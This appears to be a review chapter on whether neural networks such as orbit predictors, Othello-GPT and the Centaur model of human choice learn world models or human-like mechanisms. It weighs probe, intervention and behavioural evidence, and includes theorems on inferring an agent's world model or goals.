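Astronomers could predict the planets' positions before they understood gravity. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the law of force behind them.

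They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new ones. They then trained it a little on a different task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that already organises orbits by Newton's quantities should quickly learn to predict anything that depends on them in a simple way, such as gravitational force. This force is proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's, divided by the square of the distance between them.

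After training on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on the forces in 10,000 other systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass.

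Some of this failure may come from the task. A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a light planet and a heavier one can follow the same path even though the sun pulls harder on the heavier one. A model could therefore predict positions perfectly without distinguishing the two. The comparison system that did recover Newton's law received the masses directly. But the problem with mass cannot explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

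Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins were initially unrelated. Even after training, the best linear probe for a coordinate explained only 86 per cent of its variation, and a network needs accurate positions to compute accurate distances and forces.

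Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and forces with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, probes recovered forces (R² of about 0.999) better than the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

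The Keplerian and Newtonian networks can nevertheless have the same formal structure. Given the sun's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. The ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel in turn determine its position and velocity. Each description converts into the other, much as an ant's northward and eastward coordinates convert into a distance and an angle. Perfect predictions of the planet's position would fit both networks, so they could not show whether a network computes forces.

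The difference shows when the data are noisy, as it does for the ant. The networks given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Liu and colleagues describe the short-context network as having discovered physics, but it was worse at predicting the planets' positions. Their evidence for both descriptions also comes only from probes, without interventions.

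### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of Othello-GPT, the network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. One version learned from 20 million random games and the other from about 110,000 championship games. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

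Memorised games could not explain this. There are four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on games that began with only three of them. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, but slightly more complex probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent in the best layer. On an untrained network, the same complex probes misclassified about 26 per cent, so their accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

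In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", so the same signal means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe cannot reverse its reading depending on whose turn it is. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were highly accurate.

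To test whether the network uses this internal board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe reported one disc as a different colour. They repeated the change in each later layer, because the network would otherwise partly restore the original board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites this experiment and a simpler version by Nanda and colleagues as confirmation that the board has a causal role. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven families of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and presented a comparison of their representations as further evidence that such models learn the board.

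### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also ran their behavioural tests on Li and colleagues' two networks, so we can compare the results with those of the probes.

| Othello network | Best probe error | Compression | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 1.7% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship games | 9.4% | 0% | 27% | 5% |

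Both kinds of evidence favour the network trained on random games. Among the taxi networks, too, the one trained on random walks had both the most accurate probe and the best behavioural scores. Random play and random walks visit many states that experts and efficient drivers avoid, which is probably why networks trained on them learn more of the structure.

However, the weaker networks look much better on the probes than on the behavioural tests. An error rate of 9.4 per cent on a board of 64 squares still means about six wrong squares. A probe of the random-walk taxi network could find the taxi's location 99 per cent of the time, yet the network often treated two routes to the same place differently, so it apparently did not make full use of this information.

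In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This suggests that the networks had kept just enough of the board to predict the next move.

The researchers tested this idea on a simpler task, in which a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The three middle positions allow the same moves, although they are different distances from the ends. After training on new tasks, networks of every type confused two states more when both had the same legal moves.

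This result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues showed that the internal board affects how the network predicts moves, which is the task it learned. Vafa and colleagues asked whether further training builds on that board, which it may not do even if the board is there.

### Walkers on a grid

A study of an even simpler world found that networks can distinguish between states even when predicting the next step does not require it. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), researchers trained small transformers on random walks across a square grid. Every walk lasted 20 steps and had to end at a set point, so the probability of each move depended on the walker's position and the time left. The transformers learned these probabilities as well as possible.

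The researchers could trace how the network computes the position. The attention mechanism averages all the moves so far with roughly equal weight, so their order makes no difference. After right, right and up, the average is two thirds of a step to the right and one third of a step up. The network also encodes the number of moves, and multiplying the average by that number, here three, gives the position, two steps right and one up.

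In one version of the task, obstacles blocked the squares to the left and right of three positions. A walker at any of the three could only go up or down, with the same probabilities, but its later moves depended on which position it was in. Activity just after the attention mechanism still distinguished the three positions. In later layers, activity was closer to the next-step probabilities and differed more between networks trained on different versions of the task.

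The 2025 Othello results may therefore depend on which stage of the network further training draws on. Architecture matters too, since recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well without forming a separate stage for position. Probes could recover the position from their activity, but it was mixed with other information.

### What choices between goals reveal

All these networks predict sequences, whereas an agent chooses actions to reach goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a model of its environment. An experimenter can recover this model from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

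The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal may also offer several such sequences and count as achieved if the agent completes any of them. The same goal and the same history always lead to the same action.
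- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect one.

To see how choices reveal probabilities, suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push and then shuts again. The experimenter lets the robot choose between raising its left arm first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most r times in ten pushes, and raising its right arm first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

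The chance of at most r openings is 38 per cent when r is 2, so the right arm is better, and 65 per cent when r is 3, so the left arm is better. A perfect agent therefore switches arms at r = 3, and dividing this by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The experimenter can repeat this for every action in every state.

An imperfect agent switches less precisely. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could choose either option when r is 2 or 3, but it must still choose correctly when r is 1 or 4. The switch must come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4.

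More pushes narrow the range. If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when n = 100 and at most 0.007 when n = 10,000. If an agent can pursue goals with 10,000 subgoals, we can infer P from its choices to within about 0.02, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent.

Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is almost 0.005, nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

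The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Real agents will not meet the success condition for every goal, so the researchers tested their method on an agent that did not. They trained it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, but the average error of the recovered model was still low. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

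The taxi networks' results are consistent with the theorem. The networks performed well on ordinary trips, but the shortest-path network failed to navigate correctly after a few detours, so it was far from succeeding at every goal from every state.

### Coin tosses and blindfolds

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of these assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random. The experimenter looks for the value of r at which the agent becomes more likely to raise its left arm than its right. This requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a fair coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the guarantee is weaker.

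The second extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their environment, even those that see nothing. Because the goal has no time limit, a blindfolded robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. Its only important decision is which arm to raise at the start, and to choose well it needs to know how likely the door is to open.

Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating goals in terms of states that the agent may never see, so the robot could succeed without knowing it. If goals referred only to the agent's observations, a blindfolded robot could perform perfectly on all of them while knowing nothing about the door. The experimenter can therefore infer a model of the hidden world only because the goals already describe that world.

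Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot can choose between one opening and several failures in a row. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.34, so a perfect agent prefers them to one opening. Four have a probability of 0.24, so it prefers the opening. These two choices alone show that the door opens with a probability between 0.28 and 0.32. With such choices, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

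### Encoded in the policy or used by the agent?

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. This matters because a lookup table could pass their test without planning.

In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With goals of up to 100 attempts, the experimenter needs at most 100 choices to estimate each one. A table of 200,000 first moves would therefore be enough for all the estimates, and the agent could wander at random after each first move. The experimenter could recover the door's probability of 0.3 from the row where the agent's choice about the door changes, but no part of the table stores that number or uses it for anything else. The knowledge in the table would come from whoever filled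 it in, as with Block's conversation machine.

The table would fail if the agent had to handle every goal that the theorem allows. Even this small environment has more than 10⁶⁰ goals that offer a choice between two single subgoals. No physical agent could store an answer to each, so the agent would have to compute its choices from something much smaller. The 2,000 probabilities are an obvious candidate. But the proof uses only a small selection of goals, so the conclusion that an agent computes with a model depends on the agent's wider abilities and on physical limits.

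Researchers with access to the agent's internals could test this directly. They might look for an internal value that corresponds to the door's probability and raise it from 0.3 to 0.6. If the agent uses the value as a model, its switch for ten pushes should move from 3 to 6, and the agent should become more likely to plan a route through the door. Changing one row of a table would not have both effects. Li and colleagues' edited Othello boards are evidence of this kind, which no theorem about behaviour can replace.

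Richens and colleagues worry that such tests are circular, because an agent that responds correctly to interventions must already have a causal model of its world. The tests would be circular if researchers assumed that the agent responds correctly, but they can intervene and observe whether it does.

### When the goals are unknown

The experimenter in the theorem sets the goals and knows how well the agent achieves them. An experimenter without this knowledge can infer the wrong world model from the same choices. Suppose the robot has misunderstood its instructions and counts the times the door stays shut instead of the times it opens. It will switch arms at r = 7, and the experimenter will conclude that the door opens with probability 0.7.

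*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the reverse problem, in which an observer knows the environment and exactly what a person would do in every state, and wants to infer the person's goals. A reward function R represents the goals by giving a value to each action in each state. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns R into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

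Someone who always chooses porridge over toast may like porridge and choose well, hate porridge and reliably choose what she hates, or have no preference and eat porridge out of habit. Each explanation fits everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

We would normally reject the second explanation as absurd, and simplicity seems to be a good reason for doing so. But it is hardly more complicated than the first. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its opposite, then

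(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Reversing both a person's goals and the way she pursues them leaves her predicted behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Describing her as pursuing the opposite goals in the opposite way is therefore about as simple as describing her as pursuing her own goals imperfectly.

The third explanation, that a person has no goals and just behaves as she does, may be simpler than the truth. It needs almost no information beyond a description of her behaviour, whereas describing her real goals and all her biases takes a lot more. A general preference for simplicity can therefore favour an explanation that nobody would accept.

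This argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity, as did the preference for an endless counter in the case of the ant. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. But the designer would already have to know the correct explanation, and a reasonable general-purpose language can express two minus signs briefly.

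The mistake could be serious for a machine that tries to help people by inferring what they want. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its result under at least one of them will fall short of the best by at least half the greatest possible shortfall. Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, because the observer in the theorem already knows what she would do in all of them.

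Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is competent at goals the researchers have chosen. They describe this as weaker than assuming rationality, which is fair, since the agent can fail often and need not have consistent preferences. But the assumption still rules out an agent that pursues the opposite of each goal, and behaviour alone could not rule out such an agent if nobody knew the goals.

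The ambiguity does not affect claims about states. The explanations of the porridge eater predict the same actions after every history, so they give the same Myhill–Nerode classes and the same minimal machine. They differ on what the states are for. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people settle such questions about one another using shared assumptions, such as which choices count as mistakes. An observer without those assumptions would have to get them from somewhere other than the behaviour.

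## Language models that reproduce human results: number comparison and Centaur

Adults take slightly longer to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 2 and 9. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer reported this distance effect in 1967. In the size effect, people compare 2 and 3 faster than 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by one. When people compare clusters of dots shown too briefly to count, they also make more mistakes if the clusters are large or nearly equal in number.

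Many psychologists take these effects as behavioural evidence for a mental number line, on which nearby positions are easy to confuse. Language models now show the same effects, and one of them, Centaur, predicts what people choose in a wide range of psychological experiments. But these models learned from text that people wrote, so they might resemble people without sharing any mechanism with them.

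### Two number lines, one set of errors

In one theory, the number line is logarithmic, so the step from 2 to 3 has length ln 1.5 = 0.41 and the step from 8 to 9 only 0.12, while the random noise is the same everywhere. In another, the line is evenly spaced but the noise grows in proportion to the number. Gallistel and the psychologist Rochel Gelman have long favoured even spacing.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic line and 0.2 times the number on the even one. To see how easily someone can tell a smaller number a from a larger number b, we divide the gap between their positions by the standard deviation of the noise in that gap. If r is the ratio b/a, this gives

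logarithmic: ln r / (0.2√2)

evenly spaced: (b − a) / (0.2√(a² + b²)) = (r − 1) / (0.2√(1 + r²)).

Both formulas depend only on the ratio of the two numbers. Moving the numbers apart raises their ratio, and adding the same amount to both lowers it, so both theories predict the distance effect and the size effect. They also predict nearly the same accuracy. Both predict 66 per cent correct answers for 8 and 9, and 92 per cent for 2 and 3. For 2 and 8, the logarithmic line predicts one error in about 2 million comparisons and the even line one in about 7,000, but lapses of attention would hide the difference.

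The agreement is another case of mimicry, though only approximate, because proportional noise on an even scale is nearly the same as constant noise on a logarithmic one. If proportional noise turns n into n(1 + e), the logarithm of the result is ln n + ln(1 + e), which is close to ln n + e when e is small.

*The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision* (Gallistel, 2021) proposes that brains store a number as a significand and an exponent, as in 8.1 × 10³. The format conveys precision as well as size. With two digits in the significand, rounding can shift a number near 81 by up to 0.5 and a number near 8,100 by up to 50, so the error again grows with the number.

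Arithmetic might distinguish the theories, because adding lengths on a logarithmic line multiplies the numbers they represent, as on a slide rule. But a brain with a logarithmic line could still add numbers by converting the lengths first, so this test depends on assumptions about which operations are easy for a brain.

### Number codes in language models

A standard transformer does the same amount of calculation to compare 8 and 9 as to compare 2 and 9, so researchers have to assume that some other property of the model corresponds to human response time. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this kind of assumption a linking hypothesis. They cite earlier work in which Shah, Sashank Varma and others assumed that people would be slower to compare two numbers if a model's embeddings of them were more alike. On that assumption,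 several language models showed the distance and size effects, and the dependence on ratio that underlies both.

The result depends on which part of a model's representation of a number one compares. Studies of addition found that some language models place numbers on a line combined with several circles. On the circle that repeats every 10, 1 and 9 are 72 degrees apart, while 1 and 5 are 144 degrees apart. Measuring similarity on that circle alone would wrongly predict that people find 1 and 9 harder to compare than 1 and 5.

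In 2025, AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the spacing between numbers inside language models shrinks as the numbers grow, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. In 2024, Amit Levy and Mor Geva found a separate circular code for each decimal digit. A model that relied on separate digits could mistake 347 for 947 as easily as for 348, whereas a model that placed numbers along a line would be more likely to mistake it for 348. One model can contain several of these codes, since different directions in its activity can carry different information. The distance effect alone does not show which code a model uses to compare numbers.

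The effect also does not require a human-like sense of quantity. Numbers that are close together appear in similar sentences, such as "we invited four or five people", and writers use small numbers more often than large ones. A model that learned only which words occur in similar contexts could acquire similar embeddings for neighbouring numbers. A size effect may not require human text either. Grant and colleagues' counting networks, which had more practice with small numbers, also made more copying errors at larger counts.

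### Ten million choices

To build Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They turned every participant's session into text, including the instructions and each choice and its result. In one experiment, people learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it.

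Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They left the original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices, not the wording of the experimenters' instructions.

The simplest test used the 10 per cent of participants whom Binz and colleagues had left out of training. Other tests also changed the experiment. Centaur had trained on a two-step task in which people choose between two spaceships and then between two aliens who may give them treasure. One test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to a two-option task. A further test used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), although the training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

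The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's choice, averaged over choices. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
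| Maggie's farm | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| LSAT questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models, which are psychologists' formulas for particular tasks, such as learning from rewards. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment.

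Some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. The cognitive model for Maggie's farm kept the parameters that Binz and colleagues had fitted to the two-option task, and it did little better than guessing among three options (1.10). LSAT questions normally have five possible answers. If the participants had five, a model that gave each the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

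Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some of the games by itself. This is harder, because the model has to continue from its own previous choices rather than a real person's. On a task with two options, it earned about as many points as people do (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options about as often.

In the two-step task, each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. Suppose somebody takes ship A, lands by chance on ship B's usual planet and finds treasure there. A person who only repeats rewarded choices will take A again, while one who considers where each ship usually goes will switch to B. Centaur's games included both patterns and mixtures of the two, in proportions similar to people's.

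People take longer to choose when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues also used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to predict response times. This accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 77 per cent for the cognitive models. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that the spread comes from the same probabilities as the predicted choices. The prediction was a real success, because Centaur had not been trained on response times, but it does not show how long any process inside Centaur would take.

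### The match to brain activity

Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they used two blocks of scans to fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from Centaur's activity, then tested it on a third block. The correlation between predicted and measured activity peaked at about 0.37, according to Da Pelo and colleagues, and Centaur did consistently better than Llama. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage in correlation was only 0.007 and was not significant at any single layer.

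A linear formula can use any information that the brain and the model have in common. The scans covered both when people were choosing and when they saw the result. Brains respond differently to the two, so a model could predict some of this activity just by tracking which part of the task was under way. The match therefore shows that Centaur's activity carries information related to what brains do in the task, but it is far from showing that the two share a process.

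### From a good prediction to a theory

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and give an example of how it might lead to one. The example uses published data from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts liked each one. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate explanations of the choices. One explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

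This rule predicted people's choices better than the strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. Binz and colleagues therefore looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A short formula that took a weighted average of the rule's two parts scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

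This is a sensible use for a model that nobody understands. But Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings, and that does not clearly follow. In their equations, each rule scores a product by a weighted sum of its ratings. The weights are 1, 1, 1 and 1 for counting positive ratings, and 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for following the best expert. Averaging the two sums equally gives another weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The strategy they rejected used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The better fit may show only that people weight the experts differently than the original study assumed.

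### Predicting choices without the task

Several critics asked what Centaur's predictions depend on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J, or removed everything except the record of the participant's key presses.

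Without the instructions, or with the false ones, Centaur still predicted people's behaviour better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. Given only the key presses, it did so on two of the four. It did best with the original text in every case, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. They nevertheless conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand the instructions.

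The key-press result is the most telling, because nobody can learn from a bare list of key presses that the task involves trees or points. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to the way people's choices depend on their earlier ones. They found that Centaur did worse than the cognitive models on some tasks when they removed those earlier choices.

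To see how much a participant's earlier choices can help prediction, suppose that half the participants repeat their last choice 90 per cent of the time and the other half switch 90 per cent of the time. A model that assumes one rate of repetition for everyone gives repetition a 50 per cent chance every time and scores 0.69. A model that infers each participant's habit from the first few presses soon scores about 0.33, whatever the task. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person as the session went on. Cognitive models that also adapted to individuals would make the comparison fairer.

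The other two changes are weaker evidence. With the instructions removed, the text still described each tree and what the participant earned or missed, so a reader could work out most of the task. The real participants never received the order to choose J, and once one of them presses another key, it is clear from the record that they aren't following it. A good predictor should then ignore the order. A more informative test would be to give people the same instruction and see whether Centaur predicts what they do.

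For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked the Centaur researchers about Liu and Ding's findings, but they had not responded when it was published. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that four tasks were too few to refute the whole programme but that the burden of proof had shifted. Burr seems right about the claim that Centaur captures human cognition, but the claim that it predicts people's choices well is unaffected, since people's habits are part of their behaviour.

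### Models that never trained on the experiments

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that Centaur's results are easy to reproduce. They used five general language models with no special training on psychological experiments to predict choices in the two-step task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58 (lower is better). All five came close to Centaur's 0.51 and did better than the cognitive model's 0.61.

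However, the models had access to a file that listed the results of each trial in advance, including which aliens would hand over treasure. People do not know this when they choose. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, hardly better than guessing. This result, which they report themselves, undermines their claim that untrained models can match Centaur. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated probabilities from 150 repeated answers to each question, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model.

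Da Pelo and colleagues' brain experiment has a similar weakness. They gave three of the models an example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce a similar pattern for every choice. The patterns correlated with those in real scans at between 0.86 and 0.93 on average. But as the researchers acknowledge, if some regions are always more active than others during the task, a model can get a high correlation by copying the example every time. The original analysis of Centaur was stricter because it tested whether the model could predict changes within each region, which a constant pattern can't do.

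Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with four features of human learning in this task, and credited it with only one, keeping information from the first choice until the reward. Centaur certainly lacks human memory limits, since it can look back over an entire session, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The case for the other two missing features is weaker, because they did not look for either in Centaur's internal activity. They argue that Centaur does not update its estimates after each reward, because its weights are fixed, and that it has no explicit record of where the spaceships tend to fly. But Othello-GPT's weights were also fixed during a game, and its activity still kept track of a changing board.

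*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to Centaur's aims, describing it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and the same method could fit any data with enough regularity. The method is that flexible, but Centaur itself is more selective. In economic games, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's choices but only 35 per cent of those made by an artificial player with similar statistics.

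### Copying and coincidence

Two students who give the same unusual wrong answer in an exam have probably misunderstood the same thing, unless one copied from the other. Language models may similarly reproduce human results because they learned them from their training data. The text probably includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results, and ordinary writing is full of human habits. Centaur was also trained directly on people's choices.

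Training a model on human data can greatly weaken the evidence that it shares a mechanism with people. Suppose a model that shares the mechanism would reproduce a certain human result with probability 0.9, and a model that works differently would do so with probability 0.1. If both kinds of model seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the result reproduced raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50 to 90 per cent. If training on human data allows the different model to reproduce the result with probability 0.8, the same observation raises the probability only to 53 per cent.

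Guest and Martin's objection to inferring a shared process from a correlation with human data is therefore especially relevant to Centaur. Scientists often make inferences of this form, and it is reasonable to do so when they would not expect the result if the theory were false. Training a model to match people removes that justification, because the match is then likely even if the model works differently from people.

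A model's failure to reproduce human behaviour is still informative, because a model that worked the way people do would also behave like them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. It also argues that nobody has severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter most to psychological theories.

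Researchers can also look for similarities to people that a model was not trained to produce. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) examined how the preferred answer changes from layer to layer in 18 language models and two vision models. One task was to name the capital of a state such as Illinois, where the correct answer, Springfield, competes with the larger city, Chicago. A medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, tended to favour the larger city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. GPT-2, the smallest, favoured the larger city throughout, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 favoured the capital throughout.

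Hu and colleagues had also asked people these questions, and recorded how long they took and how often they pressed backspace. Across the tasks with human data, adding measurements of the changes between layers to the models' final answers improved predictions of people's accuracy and hesitation. Nobody trains a model's middle layers to match human hesitation, so this is better evidence than matching answers. But it still has a simpler explanation. Writers probably mention Illinois with Chicago far more often than with Springfield, which could make the question harder for both people and models even if they answer it in quite different ways.

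### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Linguists are having a similar argument about grammar. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that language models can teach linguists something without replacing their theories. Many researchers wrote commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

One commentator, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who come to Earth and learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written. He asks why anyone who examined their brains would expect to find the same mechanisms as in ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

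Some researchers expect different systems to converge because a hard problem has fewer solutions than an easy one. Resnik replies that this reasoning may work for recognising objects but not for language, which is hard partly because it consists of several very different problems. Futrell and Mahowald think that psycholinguists have exaggerated these divisions, and point to evidence that people handle grammar and meaning together. They also compare language models to a group of sharks whose brains are easy to examine. Dolphin scientists would learn a lot from such sharks, including what catching fish requires and whether a more abstract description fits both animals.

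The reply about dolphins is a good reason to study language models, but anyone who gives it largely accepts Resnik's point about mechanisms, because sharks would help dolphin scientists even if they worked completely differently from dolphins. The example of the aliens is more useful for questions about structure, as the rule for forming questions in English shows.

We can turn "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. "The man who is tall is happy" contains "is" twice, and moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, which requires treating "the man who is tall" as a unit. Linguists call this structure hierarchical because units contain smaller units. Any aliens who always formed such questions correctly would have to distinguish main clauses from the clauses inside them, whatever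 their brains were like.

Simple sentences fit both rules, so a learner who has seen only these could adopt either. In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned to move the first verb. In a 2025 study cited by Futrell and Mahowald, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same sentences with a more realistic objective, and those models followed the hierarchical rule. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from something about the learners.

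Researchers have also used probes and causal interventions to find hierarchical structure inside language models, and some of the representations work across several languages. Futrell and Mahowald regard this as more important than producing correct sentences. But they accept that the models sometimes misanalyse sentences and do not always generalise as people would. They also say that linguistic theory still gives the best description of what people know about their language.

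Some critics argue that language models are too unlike people to be informative because they can learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language has, such as rules based purely on the order of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer with a 2024 study by Julie Kallini and colleagues, which they co-wrote. In that study, every impossible version of English was harder for the models to learn than English itself. People may also be able to learn impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment, they learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

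The problem of copying arises here too. People wrote the sentences in the training data, and those sentences have hierarchical structure. A model that predicts them well enough will need to reflect that structure, however it works. Finding the structure inside a model confirms that it can be learned from text, which many linguists had doubted, but does not show that people process sentences the same way.

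### When a good fit explains something

In August 2026, Shah and colleagues set out four stages for researchers who want to use a language model to explain human behaviour:

1. Adapt the human experiment for the model without losing the contrasts that made it informative.
2. State the linking hypothesis, which specifies what in the model corresponds to which human measurement.
3. Compare the model with people, above all in the conditions where theories of cognition disagree.
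4. Compare several models, or altered versions of one model, to find out which features the match depends on.

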